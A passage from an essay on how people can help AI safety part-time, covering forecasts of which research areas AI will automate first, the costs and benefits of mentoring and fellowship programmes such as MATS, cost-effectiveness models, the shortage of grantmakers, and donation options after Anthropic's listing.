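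Working with agents makes the most sense for someone with an unusual question and a way to recognise a wrong answer. On a popular question with a public score, that person would be competing on a much smaller budget against the same agents.

### Which areas come first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. The author scored ten areas on seven factors, combining personal judgement with ratings from AI models. The author gave the most weight to how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and how far labour, rather than computing power, limits progress. A higher score means an earlier predicted speed-up.

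| Area | Aim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting harm from a model that may be misaligned) | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
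| Scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than the supervisor) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities areas score 6.45 on average and safety areas 5.21, so the author expects most capabilities work to accelerate first. That would be dangerous, because models could become far more powerful before safety research caught up. The forecast took about a week to produce and depends heavily on how its factors are weighted. Capabilities research has clearer feedback but is more limited by computing power, which extra agents can't supply. Doubling the weight on that limit would shrink the gap in average scores from 1.24 to about 0.15.

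*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, written by a newcomer to the field, gives a different order based on how easily researchers can verify results and how much companies would gain. It puts scalable oversight first, then interpretability, with field-building, theory and the mathematical study of agents at the end. Both forecasts place theory late, but they differ sharply on scalable oversight. The April experiment suggests a reason, since weak-to-strong supervision is part of scalable oversight and agents did very well at it once somebody had chosen a way to score it. How soon a question is automated may depend less on its area than on whether it has a trustworthy measure.

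The newcomer leaned towards technical governance, evaluations and field-building partly because they seemed less likely to be automated soon. Choosing work that way is better for protecting a career than for finding the most useful work. If capabilities research does accelerate first, there is a strong case for helping to automate safety research sooner. The person who made the tenfold forecast recommends building tools for this, turning vague safety problems into measurable ones, writing detailed project proposals that agents can carry out, and publishing failed experiments. Writing proposals and publishing failed experiments suit spare hours well. Building tools is riskier, because software that automates safety experiments can often automate capabilities experiments too.

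One commenter on the newcomer's ranking expected models to automate every field at about the same time, once they learn to explore open-ended questions. If so, people would gain very little by moving to a field that looks safe from automation. They would do better to consider how soon they expect transformative AI and choose the work that is most useful before then.

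## Mentoring and training newcomers

A mentor gives up some of their own time so that someone else will do more or better research later. How much this helps depends on what the newcomer would have done without a mentor, and on whether any organisation can take them on afterwards. In 2026, thousands of people were trying to enter AI safety, and the best-known training programmes rejected more than nine in ten applicants.

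### From first interest to a job

Many people start with an introductory course. In 2022 one such course, AI Safety Fundamentals, offered places to 342 people, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, the organisers found that 123 of the 342, just over a third, were working on it more or less full-time.

The usual next step is a research fellowship, a few months working on a project under a mentor. Weronika Żurek's review of the published evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year. That is about twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted at AI safety organisations in 2025, although people who attend two fellowships may be counted twice. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places unfilled.

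MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship. Screening and scoring by AI models cut them to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of those, and 126 people, or 5.7% of all applicants, received offers.

Rejection at this stage is weak evidence that someone would be bad at research. When MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a coding test helped people get in but had almost no relation to how their mentors rated them. This may be partly because most of those admitted had good scores, which leaves little variation to compare. Żurek suggests that programmes should tell applicants who nearly got in how close they came, and pass their details on to similar fellowships.

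Chan already thought in 2023 that the field was good at getting students interested, mediocre at finding them a first research project, and poor at moving them from there into full-time research. He attributed this mainly to a shortage of people to mentor and manage them. Competition for jobs outside research is also intense. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), one organisation said that 670 people had applied for a single post in special projects.

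### Why employers want people who need little supervision

Late in 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described a shortage of supervision more than of applicants or money. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality falls, so an organisation that can afford five juniors may have time to supervise only one. It therefore looks for people who can choose their own direction and contribute at once.

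A bad hire takes up scarce senior time, so employers want strong evidence before they make an offer. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. A fellowship can therefore help even someone who learns little from it, because an established researcher sees them work for three months. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well under close supervision.

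The interviewees expected AI agents to raise the standard further. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgement about what to research.

Teichman reported impressions rather than measurements, and MATS trains the people in question. But BlueDot Impact reached much the same conclusion about independence in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Supervision also isn't the only limit on hiring, since some of the larger organisations Teichman covered had time for more staff but could not get permission to hire them.

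### What the programmes report

According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations. Żurek notes that the 80% figure covers people who took part before 2025, and that MATS's prestige helps it place fellows more easily than most programmes can.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. One of the 17 was SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

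The table lists some of the figures she collected alongside those from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, ARENA's report on its summer 2026 course, and Anthropic's account of its fellowship.

| Programme | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% working on alignment | 72 people, a 46% response rate |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 6 of 26 had full-time AI safety jobs lined up | All 26 who finished |
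| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, total or method |
| LASR Labs | 90% went on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts only |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni | 58 of 83 people, in a donation appeal |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 40% joined Anthropic | First cohort, size not given |

In the MATS survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment, and another 29% were doing research independently. ARENA teaches the engineering skills for safety research in a five-week course in London. Its six participants with jobs had all secured them before the course began. Six more had applications in progress, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA. Participants guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to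 learn it at all.

### Why a job is not the same as impact

Thomas-Walters points out that a graduate's new job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have got it without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

Evidence on the first condition comes mostly from programmes asking their own participants. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS did not separate the two answers. If the 78% covers only those who had published, it represents about 38 people out of roughly 157 alumni.

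In the same survey, 30% said they would have attended MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would have entered the field without MATS. That is plausible for some of them, but keen people still need mentors, and these respondents said only that they would have attended MATS unpaid.

The second condition has even less evidence. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 32 credited it with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. A CV, a contact or a reference can help an employer find the right person sooner, but it can also just move one applicant ahead of another.

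The organisers of AI Safety Fundamentals made a more careful estimate. Of the 105 people who moved into AI safety after the 2022 course, 85 had already said they wanted to. The organisers believed most of the other 20 would not have done so without the course. Even all 20 would be about 6% of the 342 participants. At £440 a student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of those 20 people, which is cheap if the organisers judged their own course fairly.

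Thomas-Walters proposes a better test, comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected. Scores near the cut-off are so noisy that the two groups should be very similar. If more of the admitted group are working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused much of the difference. The organisers already have the scores, and LinkedIn shows most of the outcomes. Single cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

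Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster, and that its funder, Coefficient Giving, has evaluated it in detail but hasn't published the results. He also resisted another reader's suggestion to allocate places at random, because he feared wasting the time of MATS's mentors, who are unpaid volunteers and choose their own fellows.

Other readers pointed out that a few outstanding fellows may produce most of a programme's value, which a comparison near the cut-off would miss. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. But there may be important exceptions. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS.

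### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tried to measure training programmes in a single unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model calculates:

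QARYs = role × ability × sum over future years of (share of the year spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) measured a programme's benefit by its counterfactual impact in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). It gave a scientist a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. It scored relevance as 1 for adversarial robustness, 10 for work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and 0 for research with little bearing on safety. It also reduced the value of research by 20% for each year of delay.

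CAIS's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work from year 2 to year 60. The programme moves them from a subject with relevance 0 to one with relevance 1.

10 × 0.02 × 58 × (1 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

This version leaves out the time discount. With the 20% discount, the 58 years are worth only 2.9 years, and the programme produces 0.57 QARYs, or 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

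CAIS applied the full model to four programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day event for school students; MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates; a student group at a top university; and research stipends for undergraduates. The table shows QARYs per $1 million as CAIS added each set of inputs.

| Inputs included so far | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
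| Chance of each career, and role weights | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

For comparison, paying an exceptional scientist to switch to trojans research for a year scores 170 QARYs per $1 million. This scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a subject with ten times the relevance, so the year counts as 84 QARYs after small deductions.

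The ranking of the four programmes is more informative than the totals, but it is still uncertain. CAIS describes most of its inputs as first guesses, and it did not discuss those for Atlas with the key organisers. A result could change by a factor of 1,000 depending on which of two plausible views of research relevance is used. The model also covers only the participants' own careers, so a job counts in full even if another applicant would have done it just as well. It assigns no value to work in policy or operations.

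### A mentor's calculation

The same unit works for one mentor. Suppose you spend three hours a week for 13 weeks on a newcomer, with an hour for the meeting and two for reading drafts and answering questions. That is 39 hours you could have spent on your own research. To compare the two uses, convert the mentee's future work into hours of research as good as yours:

hours gained = 2,000 × chance that their path changes × years of research that follow × share that would not otherwise happen × value relative to your own research

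Suppose the mentee has a 5% chance of entering AI safety only because of you, close to the 6% from the 2022 course, and would then do five years of research worth half as much per hour as yours. The earlier example of a post with a good runner-up gives a share of about 0.4.

2,000 × 0.05 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 hours

The last column of the table shows how likely mentoring must be to change the mentee's path for it to be as valuable as doing your own research.

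| Case | Hours gained at a 5% chance | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 2% |
| 20% annual discount, with the mentee's research starting in a year | 48 | 4% |
| Only one year of research before transformative AI | 20 | 10% |
| Junior posts easy to fill (share 0.1) | 25 | 8% |
| Experienced newcomer (share 0.8, research as good as yours) | 400 | 0.5% |

Mentoring can also help people who would have entered the field anyway. A 20% chance of bringing someone's first research job forward by six months adds 2,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40 hours, which is enough on its own to offset the mentor's time. The mentee's project may be useful too. If they work on it for 10 hours a week and you apply CAIS's weight of 0.1 for a PhD student, it adds another 13 hours.

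The chance that you will change someone's path is the hardest number to estimate, and it depends on whom you mentor. Fellows at a highly selective programme are more likely to succeed without you than a capable engineer who knows nobody in the field. Bad mentoring can also do harm. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had made them feel they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement.

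### Graduates who join AI companies

Some people in the field doubt the value of training researchers who mostly want to work at the leading AI companies. Those companies can recruit for themselves, and a safety researcher there may later move to work that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's fellowship is an example, since it is partly a way for the company to find staff.

In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, and two more alumni reported it later. But people on safety teams at AI companies generally counted themselves as working on alignment, and more than half of the alumni did not reply. The survey is some evidence that alumni aren't moving into capabilities work in large numbers, but it doesn't show whether safety work inside a company reduces risk. A mentor who thinks it does not should value research by graduates who join these teams at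 near zero, or below zero if it helps the company release dangerous models sooner.

### Too many juniors or too few researchers

Thousands of fellows finish each year, so another junior researcher may simply compete with them for the same jobs. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* argues instead that key institutions still compete fiercely for a small pool of qualified, productive people who know the field well. Both can be true, because many people can carry out a project under supervision but few can run one alone. A mentor therefore adds more by helping someone become independent than by bringing in another beginner.

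Chris Clay argues in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) that most programmes select for research and leave too few people for advocacy and running organisations. Mentors can help without starting a new programme by telling mediocre researchers who are good at organising about jobs outside research. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship.

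### Recruiting senior people

An experienced researcher can start sooner than a student and may be able to supervise others. In CAIS's model of programmes for people already working in machine learning, a $110,000 workshop at a major conference scored 3,300 QARYs per $1 million, about ten times as much as the undergraduate stipends. Much of that advantage comes from discounting future research by 20% a year, which makes one year of research now worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when an undergraduate would finish a PhD. The score also depends on the assumption that a workshop changes what people work on, and Chan could not tell how much his own crowded workshop had achieved.

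Experienced professionals often have trouble moving into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 such professionals and 7 organisation leaders or recruiters. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers screened people on whether they had attended the right events or knew the community's vocabulary, which has little to do with professional skill. Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may have had more difficulty than is typical.

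One person can help by approaching people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes Praxis, an event that took no applications. Its organisers invited talented debaters they already knew and introduced them to AI safety. An engineer could do the same with a few former colleagues. Chan suggested that a PhD student could influence their professor and lab mates, ideally at a university with little AI safety research. He advised people without academic credentials or seniority against trying to recruit senior academics, who are more likely to listen to their peers.

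### Roles that fit into spare hours

Mentoring is one of the easier roles to combine with a job. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so many mentors have only one or two fellows. Kidd says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, which suggests adding a good mentor often creates a place for another fellow. The mentors MATS alumni found least useful generally had very little time or less mentoring experience, so someone with three free hours a week should take on one person rather than four.

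People can teach in shorter blocks. ARENA rotates its teaching assistants, invites researchers to give evening talks, and arranges one-on-one conversations with alumni who now work in AI safety. Facilitating an introductory course takes a few hours a week, though some providers pay people to do it half-time.

A research manager helps several researchers plan their projects, notices when one of them is stuck and makes sure they get feedback, while a mentor supplies the technical judgement. Żurek lists research managers among the hardest people to find and notes that they don't need to be great researchers. One of MATS's managers spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team, and another was a software engineer and productivity coach. Research management is normally a regular job, but someone with a few hours a week can do a small version of it for two or three independent researchers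 by agreeing on a plan with each and checking every week what has changed.

Teichman's employers gave weight to references from researchers they knew and little to anyone else's, so a newcomer whose mentor is from outside AI safety will probably need a second supervisor those employers would recognise. But the same employers also wanted people who could find their way around a large codebase and coordinate with a team. An experienced engineer can teach both by giving the newcomer a real project and reviewing every change they make.

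## Grantmaking and giving

Newcomers need funding once they finish their training. Most organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board rely largely on grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and someone had to review and approve each one.

### How a grant happens

Grantmakers first have to find something to fund. Some publish a request for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects at once. Others go to conferences, or read new research and ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he first looks for whatever would let him reject a proposal soonest, so that weak applicants don't wait long and strong ones get most of his time.

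AI safety grantmakers rarely calculate the cost-effectiveness of a whole project. They rely more on rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants, and save calculations for smaller questions such as how many people will attend a conference.

To judge the people behind a proposal, the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts, because applicants have good reason to make themselves look good. 80,000 Hours gives an example blended from real cases, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide how much to hold this against the proposal, and how to monitor the team if the grant goes ahead.

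Grantmakers rarely have to accept or reject a proposal as it stands. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and cut another, making the second half of a grant depend on milestones, or suggesting a role the applicant had not thought of hiring for.

The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for a senior colleague or a donor. A grant that seems obvious after months on a subject may not seem obvious to a busy chief executive, so the recommendation has to explain what the decision depends on and how good the evidence is. After the grant is paid, the grantmaker may talk to the grantee once a year or every other week, help them hire, and eventually decide whether to renew. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because they had not understood earlier criticism.

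### Creating projects that nobody has proposed

In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what is missing and looks for people to start it. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gives the example of a credible scorecard for AI companies. The funder, Coefficient Giving, would search for a strong founder and help them set up the organisation quickly. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewing grants, and Coefficient closed one of its requests for proposals to free up staff time for it.

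A grantmaker can also suggest new work to an existing group. Hazell thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, should run a fellowship in practical policy skills, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to start one. The institute had already considered the idea, so he can take only part of the credit.

Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient on other work, such as strategy memos, introductions and hiring. He warns that active grantmaking is often poorly defined and that people who need clear tasks can lose a lot of time on it.

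### The case for more grantmakers

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time equivalent staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 counting programme leaders, advisers and similar roles. He spent about 20 minutes on these figures and has low confidence in them. He expected the money these people direct to grow from hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 to more than $1 billion in 2026.

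In May, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient alone expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved would usually go unspent for another year.

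All three sources have an interest in this argument. Hazell had just left Coefficient and was about to join the Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder that he includes in his list of places to apply. Muehlhauser is a managing director at Coefficient and was advertising jobs there. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose review quotes both men and was written by a former Coefficient employee. They know the work well, but because they all have ties to Coefficient, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. 80,000 Hours does report that other major funders have the same problem.

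*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, gives rough figures for the main funders. The table shows nine of them.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
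| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | 1 |
| Total | $541M | $1,780M | 107 |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give through each other. Even so, funding appears to have more than tripled in a year. Coefficient's $1 billion comes to about $14 million for each of its 70 staff, well below Muehlhauser's $30 million, although some of the 70 probably manage or support the people who investigate grants.

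### The argument in May 2026

In a comment on Hazell's post, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why funders didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want these jobs. Hazell replied that the hardest hires to find were fairly senior people, with perhaps six years' experience, who could manage others and set strategy. Funders are also slow to trust newcomers with large sums, because a busy manager can check a researcher's paper more easily than a grantmaker's judgement. Hazell added that Coefficient had probably hired too slowly.

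When Muehlhauser's appeal appeared, Alexander objected that an employer who needs six years' experience should say so before thousands of people apply. Muehlhauser said several of his colleagues had joined straight from university or graduate school and directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But Coefficient could hire only a limited number of such people before it needed more managers.

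Alexander also named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. If Coefficient had money to spare, why weren't they fully funded? Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four general reasons:

- a group may want to depend less on Coefficient
- its extra spending may do some good, but too little to meet Coefficient's standard
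- it may have found a use for more money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't keep checking
- its renewal may be waiting for someone to look at it.

Only the last two reasons are staff shortages. Hiring would not solve the first, and the second is a decision to save the money for something better. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

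Alexander found the Survival and Flourishing Fund even harder to explain. It hires temporary recommenders, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is too hard to do well, the fund is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that he knew of problems with some of the fund's grantees, and that most new staff time at Coefficient would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which the fund does little of. So Coefficient seems to lack people who can get new organisations started more than people who can assess existing ones.

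Another commenter doubted that there was a shortage. They extended McAleese's counts to 2026 and got about 1,400 people in AI safety, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. At ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have about three organisations to cover. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should include everyone who could work in AI safety if they had funding. The commenter replied that this might include nearly everyone on Earth, and that a surplus of money could equally mean that some grantmakers should do AI safety work themselves.

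The bulletin lists 226 grants by Coefficient in 2025, about three per current staff member. The team was smaller then and the list leaves out unpublished grants, so the true number per person is higher. It is still low, which suggests that each grant takes a lot of time or that staff spend much of their time on other work.

Coefficient often ends a hiring round with fewer people than it planned, because it won't hire anyone below its standard. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications", but a commenter later shared a rejection email that mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Several readers asked why hiring a slightly weaker grantmaker would be worse than leaving millions unspent. Muehlhauser's main answer was that managers' time is scarce too.

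Someone who gets an offer has more reason to accept it if the job would otherwise stay empty, whether or not the employer's standard is sensible. In the earlier example, raising the chance that the job would stay empty from 30% to 60% increased the share a person adds from 0.405 to 0.66. This doesn't help the great majority of applicants, who spend hours applying and get no offer.

### Could funders investigate less?

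One reader suggested that Coefficient investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,600 hours a year. If they spend 40 hours on each grant, they can make 40 grants worth 1 unit each. If they spend 10 hours, they can make 160 grants worth perhaps 0.8 units each, which raises the total from 40 units to 128. But if there are only 50 reasonable proposals, the quicker method also yields 40 units (50 × 0.8). The grantmaker would then have 1,100 hours left to find new projects.

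A reply in the thread said funders were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier. Another pointed out that legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, even if they are small, and that donors' restrictions limit what a grantmaker can approve.

A commenter who thought good proposals were scarcer than money reached a different conclusion from Muehlhauser. The commenter argued that more grantmakers would then help only if active grantmaking works, and had not seen enough evidence that it does. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has had strong success with it so far, and Hazell says many of the best examples he knows are too sensitive to publish. Because the published examples are nearly all successes, someone considering the job could ask a funder how many of the projects it started have failed.

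### Rejected proposals and harmful grants

A proposal that other funders have turned down may have a flaw they noticed. This problem, called adverse selection, matters most to small funders who look for neglected projects. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are good, and a large funder supports 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 60 proposals left, only 12 (20%) are good.

If the large funder had time to read only half of the 100 proposals, 80 would be left, and 26 of those, about a third, would be good. A shortage of grantmakers therefore makes rejection weaker evidence of a flaw. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay promising proposals because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. A donor can ask applicants which funders turned them down and whether anyone gave a reason.

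*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a statement by an anonymous independent grantmaker, goes further and calls adverse selection unimportant, because the grantmaker sees many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while prestigious ones receive huge sums. A reader objected that grantmakers who ignore other funders' opinions will tend to overrate neglected projects. The reader added that those who rely too heavily on these opinions will repeat other funders' mistakes, and knew of no quick way to find the right balance.

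Some grants also do harm. A commenter in the May thread thought that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted the funder to publicly examine what went wrong. One case among hundreds doesn't show that the average grant is bad, but the harm from helping to build a leading AI company could outweigh the good from many other grants if that company makes catastrophe more likely. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about smaller regrets, including advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

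### What a year's delay costs

Hazell suggests comparing what you would produce as a single researcher to what you could make happen with a year of work and $10 million to $30 million. If one person's work costs $200,000 a year including overheads, that money pays for 50 to 150 years of it.

This greatly overstates the grantmaker's contribution, because somebody would probably spend the money later. On Muehlhauser's account it would wait about a year. If money for AI safety loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the rate CAIS used for research in its model of training programmes, moving $30 million a year sooner is worth:

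$30 million − (0.8 × $30 million) = $6 million

That assumes the new grantmaker's choices are as good as the ones the funder would have made later. The table shows what happens if they are worse.

| Case | Equally good grants | Grants 10% worse | Grants 20% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30M would wait one year | $6M | $3M | $0 |
| $30M would wait three years | $14.6M | $11.6M | $8.6M |
| Half of the $30M would go out on time anyway | $3M | $0 | −$3M |
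| $100M would wait one year | $20M | $10M | $0 |

A high hiring standard makes sense if the delay is only a year, because someone whose grants are 20% worse then adds nothing, but it makes much less sense if the delay is three years. Which row applies depends partly on renewals. A new grantmaker may handle a large renewal that a colleague would have approved on time, and the whole amount will still count towards their $30 million.

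The 20% is also uncertain. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that delay does much more harm than people assume, because elections pass and new researchers and organisations need years to become useful. Its author works in AI safety communications and field-building, and gives no figure. Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years might use 50%, which raises the $6 million to $15 million.

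At $200,000 a year, the $6 million pays for 30 years of work. If the people funded would have done half as much good without the grant, and their work is worth half as much per hour as yours, this is equivalent to 7.5 years of your own research. Multiplying by the 0.66 for a post that is hard to fill reduces that to about 5 years. A year in an ordinary research post, with a share of 0.405, adds 0.4 years. Under these assumptions, grantmaking is about 12 times as valuable as research if the grants are equally good and about 6 times as valuable if they are 10% worse, but it adds nothing if they are 20% worse.

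The large advantage applies only to people who can get such a job and do it well. Hazell thinks the work suits people who notice gaps, judge others accurately and prefer breadth to depth. Someone who wants to spend six months on one technical question would probably dislike it. Grantmakers get little public credit and have to disappoint people who depend on them. 80,000 Hours warns that the experience may not count for much outside AI safety.

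### Funding work in spare hours

The clearest way to do grantmaking part-time is to serve as a temporary recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), twelve recommenders took part in a round expected to distribute $34.92 million, or about $2.9 million per recommender. Recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and the fund combines their estimates with Tallinn's.

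For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to have six recommenders for its main track, with $10 million to $20 million, and three for each of its freedom and fairness tracks, with $2 million to $4 million per track. The fund chooses its recommenders itself, so a newcomer can't simply volunteer.

The delay calculation doesn't apply here, because the fund will distribute its budget whoever takes part. A recommender adds value by choosing better than their replacement would have. If their $2.9 million does 5% more good, they have added the equivalent of about $145,000 in grants in a month or two of work.

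Regrantors make grants with money that someone else has given them. On Manifund, a public funding platform, they decide independently and can sometimes send money within days. According to the bulletin, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 worth about $6 million in total, an average of roughly $26,000. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method but aims to take less of people's time and to run four rounds a year.

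Guest fund management used to be another way into grantmaking. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* describes how the fund, which had been giving away about $1.35 million a year, began to use temporary managers after a change of chair in 2021. Chan's 2023 list of options included chairing the fund, but this is no longer possible because the fund is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that many other funders now make the kinds of grants the fund once made almost alone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the replacement fund will have a full-time team, which probably leaves less room for people with other jobs.

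Anyone can practise grantmaking without permission. 80,000 Hours suggests reading a fund's published grants, deciding what you would have asked before approving them, and writing up your own donations in detail. A commenter in the May thread proposed that Coefficient let more people make very small grants and promote those who do well. This would give funders better evidence of skill than an application form and require less effort from applicants, but Coefficient had not announced such a scheme in the thread.

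### Donations and earning to give

A donor needs no one's approval and can give to projects that large funders avoid. Suppose an engineer can earn $100 an hour after tax by working 300 extra hours a year. That $30,000 would pay for 300 hours of someone else's work at $100 an hour ($200,000 for a 2,000-hour year). Earning to give is then better than spending the 300 hours on a side project if the recipient would use the time better than the engineer and would not have found the money elsewhere.

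The second condition has become harder to meet. If Coefficient would cover whatever a well-known research group still needs, a $30,000 gift mostly saves Coefficient $30,000 that it may be unable to spend for a year. *We need unhobbled donors* recommends giving early to new projects that larger funders could expand later. It also suggests supporting groups that need to stay independent of AI companies. METR, for example, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation.

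The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of organisations that could use more than Tallinn gave them, which saves a small donor much of the research. It also offers some groups matching pledges, under which a $1,000 donation might bring in another $2,000. The donor should not count all $3,000 as their own impact, because the fund might have given its $2,000 to another good project.

Donors who prefer to let a fund choose projects for them have fewer familiar options. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the two funds it had supported, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, are both making their last grants in late 2026. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund once that fund has a track record.

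### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. The listing may eventually bring AI safety more money than all its current funders combined, but very little of it is available yet. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of funding.

| Source | Size | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, worth $74 billion at $87.64 each | No timetable announced |
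| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $23 billion pledged and $53 billion matched, at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price | Up to a year after the listing, with some shares free at around 180 days |

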